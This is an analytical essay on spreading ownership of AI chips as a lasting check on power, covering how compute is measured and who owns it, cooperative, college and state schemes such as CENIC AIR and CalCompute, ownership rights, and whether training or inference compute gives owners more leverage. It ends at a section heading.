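# Distributing ownership of AI compute as a lasting check on power

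## What distributing compute means and why it is proposed as a check on power

Distributing compute means spreading legal ownership of the specialised chips that run AI among many owners, such as citizens, cooperatives, towns, public bodies or countries. Today a few very large companies hold most of those chips. People who want to distribute them mostly have a political reason. Governments and firms have always needed ordinary people's work, which gave those people bargaining power. If AI ends up doing the work, owning a share of the chips might replace some of that lost power, because no ruler or company could then run AI at scale without the consent of many owners.

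This argument depends on several linked claims, some much stronger than others.

### Chips, data centres and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor that does an enormous number of simple calculations at once. Running an AI model mostly means multiplying and adding big tables of numbers, which these chips do far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, Google designs its own, called the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Companies install them by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. A data centre draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it, according to the *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. "Compute" is the usual word for the processing capacity of these chips once they are installed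 and running.

Compute is used for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers using huge amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

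Chips differ a lot in speed, so a plain count of them is nearly useless. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For each type of chip the sum is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of that chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

The operations counted are calculations on short, 8-bit numbers, which developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of them per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that these figures are based on specifications and that actual performance can differ.

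### Where a machine stands, who owns it, who uses it, who can stop it

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI company known as xAI before SpaceX took it over. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Control over this compute is divided. SpaceXAI owns the machines, Anthropic runs its models on them, and they are subject to American and Tennessee law. Anthropic can halt its own jobs, SpaceXAI can presumably shut the machines down and face a lawsuit, and a court or government agency might order either company to stop.

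People run these four things together all the time, and a scheme for dispersal can get one right and miss the rest.

The location of compute shows which country's police could enter the data centre, but it is a poor guide to ownership because American companies often build abroad. Since 2022, 72% of the world's compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Nvidia uses the sales category "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that companies, and seldom states, appear to own most of those projects. A country can host a data centre, subsidise it and present it as a national project without the state or its citizens owning any of the chips.

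A data centre that carries one company's name may belong partly to outside investors through a joint venture, or serve as collateral for a loan, in which case a lender could end up owning it. Epoch AI attributes chips to owners without strict legal criteria, because it aims to describe which companies control the compute. Its figures are the best public ones, but they mix legal ownership with control to some degree, and a dispersal scheme has to keep the two separate.

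Operational control, the practical power to decide what a machine runs and to stop it, is the hardest of the four to count because it depends more on contracts, passwords and physical access than on anything that shows up in sales records. In one fairly clear case, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on its own machines. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but, in Epoch AI's reading, has no operational control over that compute. A citizen who held title to a chip in somebody else's data centre and received monthly rent for it could easily have no operational control either.

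### The argument from lost leverage

Rulers have had to bargain with people whose work they needed. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) set out a historical version of this argument, though they have doubts about it. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry made it worthwhile to educate workers and bring them together in cities. Literate people who live close together can much more easily organise a strike if they are denied political representation.

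*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument, in which economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably fed, healthy and willing, regardless of how anyone votes. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because they work. Even regimes that did appalling things to their subjects needed people to function, which gave people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs.

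AI may remove this dependence. Older machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete with people across nearly the whole range of cognitive work, which would leave workers far fewer tasks to move to. Unions lose their leverage once an employer can use AI instead of their members. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

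Drago and Laine (2025) named this worry in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of some states with oil or minerals to neglect their people because their money comes from those resources. Drago and Laine argue that with AI that can replace most workers, powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in regular people in much the same way.

If machines do the work, their owners could refuse to provide something the powerful need, as workers once could. Trammell and Ho illustrate this with an extreme thought experiment in which every citizen owns some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then switch off capital as strikers withdraw labour. Whether the comparison with strikes holds depends on who else has machines to offer. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish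 and would carry immense risks if done badly. They use it to show what tangible control would look like, as opposed to a promise of income.

There are two reasons to distribute ownership of compute directly rather than give people money to buy chips or shares if they want them. First, cash payments last only as long as the state is willing to make them, and that willingness is in doubt. Second, Trammell and Ho point out that concentrated control of capital could harm everybody in an economy that runs on capital, so one person's holding also protects others. They compare this with the American Founders' case for widespread gun ownership. People tend to buy too little of such goods because each pays only for their own benefit. That would justify a public policy of spreading ownership, provided that the holdings do protect people.

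Publishing AI models may not be enough to distribute power over AI. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto that promised to distribute superintelligence widely and praised open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The law professor Goodman (2026) responds in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that "control over compute is a tool of domination" as powerful as any secret model. Anyone who downloads a model still needs machines to run it, and the companies that own the machines decide who gets how much and at what price. This seems right, but it doesn't lead straight to dispersed ownership, because regulating the owners is another option. Goodman's own remedies include duties on cloud companies to serve all customers fairly, public disclosure of who gets the capacity, and some compute in public hands.

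The last step in the argument is that dispersal has to happen early. Any serious dispersal would cost a great deal of public money or take something from very rich companies, and those companies would fight it. People can win that fight while elections, strikes and income taxes still matter, but afterwards they would have to rely on goodwill. Trammell and Ho make a milder version of the point, arguing that new technology keeps adding ways to distribute control over machines and that these are worth using before the politically feasible options begin to shrink. One difficulty is that voters would have to adopt the scheme before most of them feel any need for it.

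### Rich states already support people they do not need

Trammell and Ho think the lost-leverage view may be too fatalistic, and they give a good reason. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value much, such as the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They suggest that such an arrangement might last because rich citizens fund a legal system that would punish any one of them who stopped paying taxes. It need not end when the recipients stop being useful.

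Pensions are decent evidence that a state will support a minority whose work it doesn't need while it needs most other people's, but much weaker evidence about a state that needs hardly anyone's. All those countries still depend on workers. Pensioners are former workers, current workers expect to become pensioners, and both groups vote in systems that took shape while states needed labour. Kulveit and colleagues remark that it is hard to appreciate how much institutions depend on human work because nobody has ever seen them without it.

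Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, and they point both ways. Some do neglect their people. Alaska, on the other hand, pays its residents a dividend from a state fund, and Norway uses its fund to help pay for a generous welfare state. Norway was a settled democracy well before it struck oil, which gives some comfort to each side. Good institutions can outlast the arrival of easy money, and it matters a lot that they were there first. (Norway also still needs its workers, so even this is only part of a test.)

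The lost-leverage argument therefore seems more like a reason to take precautions than a forecast. Even Trammell and Ho, after their reply, find it easy to see why someone would want a stronger guarantee than the continued good behaviour of the wealthy. But it is far from clear that ownership is the right safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people stay comfortable, partly through owning capital, but gradually lose influence as AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. They think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing that.

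### Who holds compute now

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million were operating by then, because chips take weeks or months to install. Dividing the 20 million equally would provide roughly one for every 400 people on Earth.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and data-centre companies, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 63% of the world's compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had around a quarter. The data do not capture every owner, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but ownership clearly became more concentrated, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that compute will spread by itself. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, smaller AI-focused cloud firms such as CoreWeave, businesses that want their own machines, and scientific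 bodies such as the American national laboratories.

Compute use looks quite different from ownership. The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who mainly owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
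| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, between 38% and 51% of what was operating. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers or to systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

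OpenAI is at the top of that table but owns very little of the hardware it uses, and the same is true of Anthropic. This is probably the most important fact in the data for a dispersal scheme, because a company can control more than a million H100-equivalents by renting them, while owning almost none. If a government divided the hyperscalers' holdings among all households, and the households leased their shares to the highest bidder, OpenAI and Anthropic could rent from them and carry on much as before.

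Their use is also growing quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. As a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. They would then use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

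The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The newest figure, from November 2026, is a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over a year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this with a 4.6-fold rise in the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips are better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Suppose a public trust owned 5% of the world's compute and bought nothing more. At 2.6-fold growth, its share would fall to 1.9% after a year and 0.7% after two, and its share of the capacity to run agents would be even smaller.

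### What a scheme has to get right

The first requirement is leverage, because without it the others hardly matter. Owners must be able to refuse something that a powerful user needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Legal ownership alone doesn't give them this ability, as the rental market shows. Their leverage also depends on how scarce chips are. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen by around 30% that year, so a customer who was refused would have had some trouble finding spare machines. In a glut, the same refusal might have little effect.

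Ownership also has to stay distributed. Owners can sell their compute, lease it out on long contracts, or fail to keep up with growth fast enough to shrink a 5% share to 0.7% in two years. A scheme that distributes compute once and then lets it return to a few owners only delays concentration briefly, possibly at enormous expense.

Owners of distributed compute would still depend on a few suppliers. By Epoch AI's count, five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Even a million separate owners would have to buy replacement chips from these companies, so anyone who could pressure the companies could also pressure the owners.

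The remaining test is safety, which is in tension with the first. Distributing compute is meant to stop any single authority from controlling it, but it also makes it harder for any single authority to shut machines down when someone is using them to build a weapon or when an AI system is out of control. A scheme has to keep some way of stopping dangerous uses without giving the people it was supposed to restrain the power to shut machines down in ordinary circumstances.

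## Deciding who owns the hardware and what rights come with it

A plan to distribute compute must specify who owns the hardware and what the owners may do with it. "Give everyone some compute" specifies neither. It could mean legal title to a chip in a rack or a voucher for a chatbot, and a voucher wouldn't give its holder the right to refuse any use of the hardware.

### One share for every person

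Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the individual version on a podcast in 2024. He wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, with everybody getting a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a model OpenAI had yet to build. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. TechSpot noted that he never went into further detail.

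In an interview on 30 April 2026, Sam Altman said he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once did, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", a remark Weeks quotes with some suspicion in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. That month, OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund. The company's page on the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory". Neither collective ownership nor Altman's earlier proposal for a slice of compute has any rules or hardware yet.

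Taking the individual version literally means dividing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 among everyone alive:

20 million H100-equivalents ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 0.0024 each, or about 1/410 of a chip

That is about 21 hours a year on a single H100, or three and a half minutes a day. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the share would bring in around $64 a year before electricity and repairs. Nvidia's usual H100 server holds eight chips, so the smallest practical machine would belong to about 3,300 people. Even if the world's stock kept rising 2.6-fold a year, which is a very optimistic assumption, it would take a little over six years to reach one H100-equivalent per person, and by then an H100-equivalent would be a much smaller fraction of what a frontier developer uses.

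Nobody can keep their share of the hardware at home, so an organization has to buy the server, house it and run it on behalf of thousands of people. Most of the real proposals are about what kind of organization that should be.

### Cooperatives and colleges

A cooperative looks like the natural candidate, since its members both own and govern it. CoCore, which launched in June 2026 and pools idle personal computers, is the nearest thing to a working compute cooperative of ordinary people. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026) describes its economics. Members trade through mutual credit, in units each worth roughly one token, the fragment of text that language models read and write. CoCore also pays patronage dividends, an old cooperative device that returns surplus to members according to how much they trade. Each user's job requests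 sit on that user's own data server, so a competing exchange could read them and offer different terms, which helps keep the operator from gaining control over members.

CoCore is also tiny. In its launch post, Graze calls it an experiment "held together with tape", with one exchange running, and warns people not to trust it with confidential work. The long-term hope is a network of ordinary people's machines that no single institution can switch off. For now these are computers on desks and in closets, which hardly count as compute by a frontier developer's standards.

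Cooperatives have run data centres before. Merk (2026), in *Cooperative Data Centers*, draws lessons from one of them, GAD eG, and concludes that the form can work when members gain efficiency, share risk and trust the cooperative culture around them. But as costs rise and the market consolidates, such cooperatives can gradually move towards demutualisation, in which members turn the cooperative into an ordinary company. AI hardware already has rising costs and a consolidating market, so anyone starting a compute cooperative now faces this risk.

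California's colleges have built a sturdier shared system called CENIC AIR, which Bruch (2026) describes in *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms*. In March 2026 it had 1,044 GPUs (the type of processor Nvidia makes for AI) and hardware at more than 20 campuses. Colleges buy their own machines and house them in their own data centres. CENIC, the network that California's colleges and universities jointly own, runs the whole system with the San Diego Supercomputer Center, including security and user support. The centre's director says that only 14 of the state's 400-odd colleges are the kind that might plausibly afford a team to do this alone. Pacific Wave's *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model* adds that a campus can join without contributing any machines, and that a campus that buys its own can choose whether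 to share them.

This arrangement spreads ownership among many holders but centralises operation, and it works, though on a very small scale. Even if every one of those GPUs counted as a full H100, OpenAI would be using about 1,700 times as much compute. If the world's AI compute were divided equally per person, California's 39 million people would get about 95,000 H100-equivalents.

More California colleges may come to own AI hardware. Whalen (2026) reports in *Why are California universities building data centers?* that the community colleges want $21 million in state funding to build their own AI network, and that the University of California is considering something similar. They want this because in-house systems can be cheaper in the long run and keep student data away from outside companies. They don't seem to be trying to restrain OpenAI. That may help keep ownership dispersed, because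 a college that saves money by owning machines will go on owning them whether or not it cares about the balance of power.

### States and national bodies

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* reports that OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did, and finds this hard to reconcile with the company's later enthusiasm for broad access. But SB 1047 had many other provisions, so the lobbying is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of the public cloud. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) revived the plan, and Newsom signed it that September.

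The new law is unusually clear about ownership. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it, and be housed within the University of California if possible. Under the last line of the same section, in the California Legislature's text, none of this takes effect until lawmakers appropriate money, which they haven't done. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the project dropped out of the state budget in May, and that an independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the Government Operations Agency's blessing. In Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*, a group seeks donations to write the report that the law requires by 1 January 2027.

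In November 2026 the agency recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute, partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. It suggested funding this with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers. As of early December, CalCompute owns no chips. The state had already negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies in June, which illustrates how much easier it is to rent AI than to own it.

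New York has gone further with Empire AI, a $400 million initiative to build public computing through a consortium of universities. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, cited it in the Santa Monica Daily Press as one sign of momentum behind public computing. Cities and regions are mostly partners or users in these plans. The CalCompute group wants to map which municipalities have computing capacity and which need it, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has a programme of state and regional hubs that would widen access to machines.

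The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which connects American researchers and teachers with compute, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later (GovExec, 2026), but it continued. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, and that the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources. Senators have reintroduced a bill that would formally establish NAIRR, MeriTalk reports.

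The $35 million pays for coordination, a web portal, training and support. The compute comes from federal, academic and private providers, and the NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania called for a "public option" for cloud computing, a service the government provides at a set price alongside private ones, as it does with parcel post. They feared that NAIRR would simply buy capacity from the biggest cloud companies, which would entrench those companies and leave researchers exposed if prices rose or the companies gave public work a low priority. NAIRR hasn't turned out quite that badly, since public supercomputing centres supply part of its compute, but a team that wins time on a partner's machine can only use it, and the partner still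 owns it.

### What an owner may do

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold separately. For compute, the important rights are to use a machine, rent it out, sell it, vote on what it does, and switch it off.

The right to use the hardware lets a college or a town run jobs that no company would bother with. Renting it out brings income but gives the tenant operational control for the length of the lease, and selling it ends the owner's stake. A right to vote matters only if other owners join in and some body counts the votes and obeys them. One owner can exercise a right to switch the hardware off without winning a majority, although whether this would give owners any bargaining power depends on how easily the user can find other machines. It also depends on the operator's cooperation if the switch is a button on a website, whereas a college with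 the machines in its own basement can unplug them even if the operator objects.

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people over capital, the assets that produce the income. Philanthropy gives people the least control. They imagine rich robot owners who value one another's cooperation and offer it only to those who make an annual gift to everyone else. Any shock or renegotiation could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Under universal basic income, the next weakest, citizens control capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it.

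A sovereign wealth fund gives the public slightly more control. The state owns shares on the public's behalf, so it can vote as a shareholder as well as legislate, and it keeps its dividends and votes even if the company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each citizen holds the assets personally rather than through the state, although the rules may restrict sales. In the strongest arrangement, citizens own the equipment itself and can switch it off.

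Trammell and Ho warn that spreading ownership more widely doesn't necessarily give citizens more control. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares aggressively might give them more say over companies than millions of small shareholders would have. Trammell and Ho also think that if only large investors can get into the best companies, managing wealth could become a natural monopoly, a business in which one large provider is cheapest. It might even be cheaper or quicker for a state to install the off switches than for millions of small shareholders to demand them. Economies of scale therefore push towards a single collective holder at every level of the spectrum, including the level meant to give people direct control.

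### Shares and credits give no possession

Only the last of those arrangements has to involve hardware. The most ambitious bill in American politics, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, proposes one of the others. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and equal board seats that the federal government could use to block decisions it considered harmful, and Americans would eventually receive dividends.

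Sanders's proposal is an odd way to spread compute, because the public would own half of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of the compute they use. But renters decide what the machines run, so half the board seats at OpenAI might well provide more operational control than owning the chips it rents. One fund, under one government, would hold the public's votes, and a president who controlled the fund would gain a new form of power over AI. Gioino reports a related objection from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank: a government that is also a major shareholder is no longer a neutral referee. Cato adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned, whereas Sanders would take private property.

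Credits are weaker still. A cloud credit is a company's promise to run a certain amount of work for its holder, and the company decides which models are on offer and how much each credit buys. Altman's slice of GPT-7 looks much more like this than like ownership, since the machines and the model would presumably stay with OpenAI and the companies that rent it data centers. In the extracts from its 2026 paper printed in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI similarly argues that taking part in the AI economy should depend on having useful, affordable AI, not necessarily on access to the most powerful models. That might be a good goal for welfare, but it gives people no check on anyone. A million owners could take their chips off the market, but if a million people declined to spend their credits, the company could sell the spare capacity to somebody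 else.

The table compares five arrangements. Several cells are inferences, because the proposals are often vague about exactly these points.

| Who holds what | Use | Rent out | Sell | Vote on use | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with Altman's slice | Yes | Yes, by reselling time | The slice only | No | No |
| A college with machines in CENIC AIR | Yes | Can share them | Presumably | Decides for its own machines | Presumably, at the plug |
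| A research team on NAIRR | If it wins time | No | No | No | No |
| A citizen under Sanders's fund | No | No | No | Indirectly, through the fund | No |
| A citizen with capital and an off switch | Yes | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Yes | Yes |

### Who controls the intermediary

The college does well in that comparison because it is big enough to own whole machines and keep them on its premises. A person with 1/410 of a chip can't do either, and has to trust whoever runs the pool.

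The number of bodies that can independently refuse a request for compute seems a much better measure of dispersal than the number of owners. If one world trust held the shares of all 8.2 billion people, whoever captured its board would control all the compute there is. If the same owners were split among 8,200 separate trusts of a million members, each trust would hold about 2,440 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI would need around 715 trusts to agree before it could assemble the 1.74 million it was using in December 2025.

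Even a separate trust can be captured from inside. One vote in a million carries very little influence, so managers would run the trust day to day, and it matters a lot who appoints them. The planning consortium in the CalCompute law, for example, was to have 14 members, with seats for labour organisations and public-interest groups, but the state's Secretary of Government Operations would choose eight of the 14. The consortium would only have designed the system and then dissolved. A permanent board appointed the same way would leave the machines largely under the influence of one administration.

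RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes a different split, this one for AI models. A public trust would own the model and never sell it, while safety-approved operators held licences to run it. Each operator would name a price for its licence, pay a regular fee based on that price, and have to give up the licence to any approved rival who offered that amount. Operators would have a reason to name what the licence is worth to them, because a low price risks losing it cheaply and a high one raises the fee. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, though only the state could buy.

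The same structure could work for a data center, and it would at least stop any operator from becoming permanent. But it allocates by willingness to pay, and RadicalxChange concedes that the highest bidder for a frontier system is whoever can earn the most revenue from it. For compute, the highest bidders would probably be the frontier developers, unless the trust's rules reserved some capacity for others.

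### Would people be safer as owners?

Defenders of ownership, including RadicalxChange, say that it survives a change of government better than a payment does. California offers a small piece of evidence. CalCompute stalled because lawmakers left it out of one budget, without repealing anything. To undo CENIC AIR, a hostile government would have to remove machines from more than 20 campuses, or cut the colleges' funding until they stopped replacing them. Both are possible, but they would take longer and people would notice. The evidence also suggests that state ownership is poorly suited to this purpose, since a new government inherits the machines the state owns.

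Another advantage of distributed ownership is that separate owners will use compute for different things, including some that a large company has little reason to support, such as independent tests of its own models. An adviser to California's community colleges also values the "end-to-end control" over student data that in-house tools would bring. These benefits are the safest part of the case for distributed ownership because they don't depend on the owners ever refusing a request.

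Weeks, like other critics, argues that if the company that profits from AI also designs and issues the public's stake, people come to depend on it as customers rather than citizens. They can't vote out its management, and they can't pay rent with compute. She would tax the companies and let elected legislatures spend the money, with Norway's oil fund as the model for collective ownership. Her argument about dependence is persuasive against Altman's slice of compute but much less so against a college that has bought its own servers, although the college still depends on Nvidia for the next batch.

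Resale is the harder objection, because it applies to any scheme that gives people something valuable they can sell. When Russia distributed shares in state enterprises to every citizen in the 1990s, well-placed buyers acquired them cheaply within weeks, and RadicalxChange concludes that the public's share belongs in a collective body that can't easily sell. Altman's version explicitly allows resale. Someone behind on the rent would be sensible to sell a $64-a-year asset for whatever it fetched, and a company that bought enough of these slices would concentrate ownership of the compute again. Forbidding sales would prevent that, but it would also leave the poorest holders with property they can't turn into money when they need it. Colleges and towns are under less pressure to sell than households, which is a decent reason to give them title.

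## Choosing between compute for training and compute for running models

A college or town that receives ownership of AI chips still has to decide whether to use them for training or for running models. Developers need training compute to make new models, so an owner who withholds it is refusing to help build the next one. Inference compute determines who can use existing models and how many copies can run at once. Withholding it is much closer to a strike, because it stops the work those models are doing.

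The same chips can often both train and run models. A developer with operational control of a machine can usually move it from answering customers to running experiments, so the owner mostly has to decide how to connect the machines and what the lease allows.

### How developers divide their own compute

OpenAI split its compute spending about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It spent about $8 billion on research and training, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, and about the same on inference. In 2024, research took a much larger share. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and three other developers. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its finances and are less certain than those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed theirs when they went public.

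| Developer | Period | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

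The training runs that produce released models account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and training compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

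To have leverage over training, compute owners would have to refuse a developer's experiments as well as its largest run. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. If owners blocked a final run, a developer in that position could cancel some experiments and use those machines instead, provided enough of them were close together. Experiments are smaller and easier to move elsewhere, which makes them harder to block.

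Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate compute for training from compute for running models. In this stage of training, the model writes many trial answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the system adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the trial answers is inference, much like answering a customer. Denain and Wu therefore assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than ordinary training does. An owner who leased out machines on condition that they be used only for inference would have trouble telling whether a batch of maths answers was going to students or being used to train the next model.

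### Which gives its owner more leverage

Withholding compute for running models affects users sooner than withholding compute for training. If the machines that serve customers stop, replies slow down or fail the same day, and income falls. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Withholding training compute delays a future model, perhaps by months, while the current models continue to sell.

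Leases delay an owner's ability to withdraw compute, whether it is used for training or for running models. An owner who has signed a five-year lease has very little leverage until year five. Many of Anthropic's compute deals last for years, some for as long as 20. Either side can end its rental agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither can give notice before January 2027, so that compute could not be withdrawn before April.

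Replacement compute for inference is scarce at the moment. In mid-2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. But Anthropic has prepared for trouble with any one supplier. Forlini describes how the company spent years building software that spreads its work across four makes of chip in several companies' clouds.

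A developer can also move its own machines between training and inference. If owners refuse it compute for inference, it can take machines from research, and if they refuse it compute for training, it can ration its customers. Either way, the developer decides which work to cut. Withholding only training capacity from OpenAI while leasing it inference capacity would therefore achieve little. The exception is compute that a cloud company runs for its own customers, such as the machines on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that service since a renegotiation in April 2026.

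The two differ most in how large a holding has to be. For a final training run, the sum is roughly:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

California's colleges have about 1,000 chips in CENIC AIR. If all of them were H100s, each could do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A reasonable guess is that they would average 25% of that peak, which is in the middle of Denain and Wu's range. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Not counting experiments, the colleges would need about nine months to train a model like that, eight and a half years for OpenAI's GPT-5, where the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations is more speculative, and about 64 years for xAI's Grok 4.

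Inference has no such threshold, because even 1,000 chips can serve a proportionate number of users from the first day. That helps owners who want AI for themselves, but it gives them little leverage over OpenAI, which was using something like 850,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025. Whether many such owners could credibly threaten to withhold their compute depends on how much they could withdraw together.

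Small, scattered holdings are also far more usable for inference than for training. Each person's request can be processed independently, so two towns can serve their own residents without exchanging data. Training requires all the machines to repeatedly synchronize one set of parameters, which is much harder over the internet.

However, inference hardware can't be divided among owners one chip at a time, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on a single chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes, and the chips that share it have to exchange data hundreds of times for each token. The links inside a rack are 18 times as fast as the network between servers, according to *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. That makes a well-connected server or rack the smallest useful holding for a model of this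 size. Smaller models can run on a home computer's graphics chip, and they are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### What sixteen chips can serve

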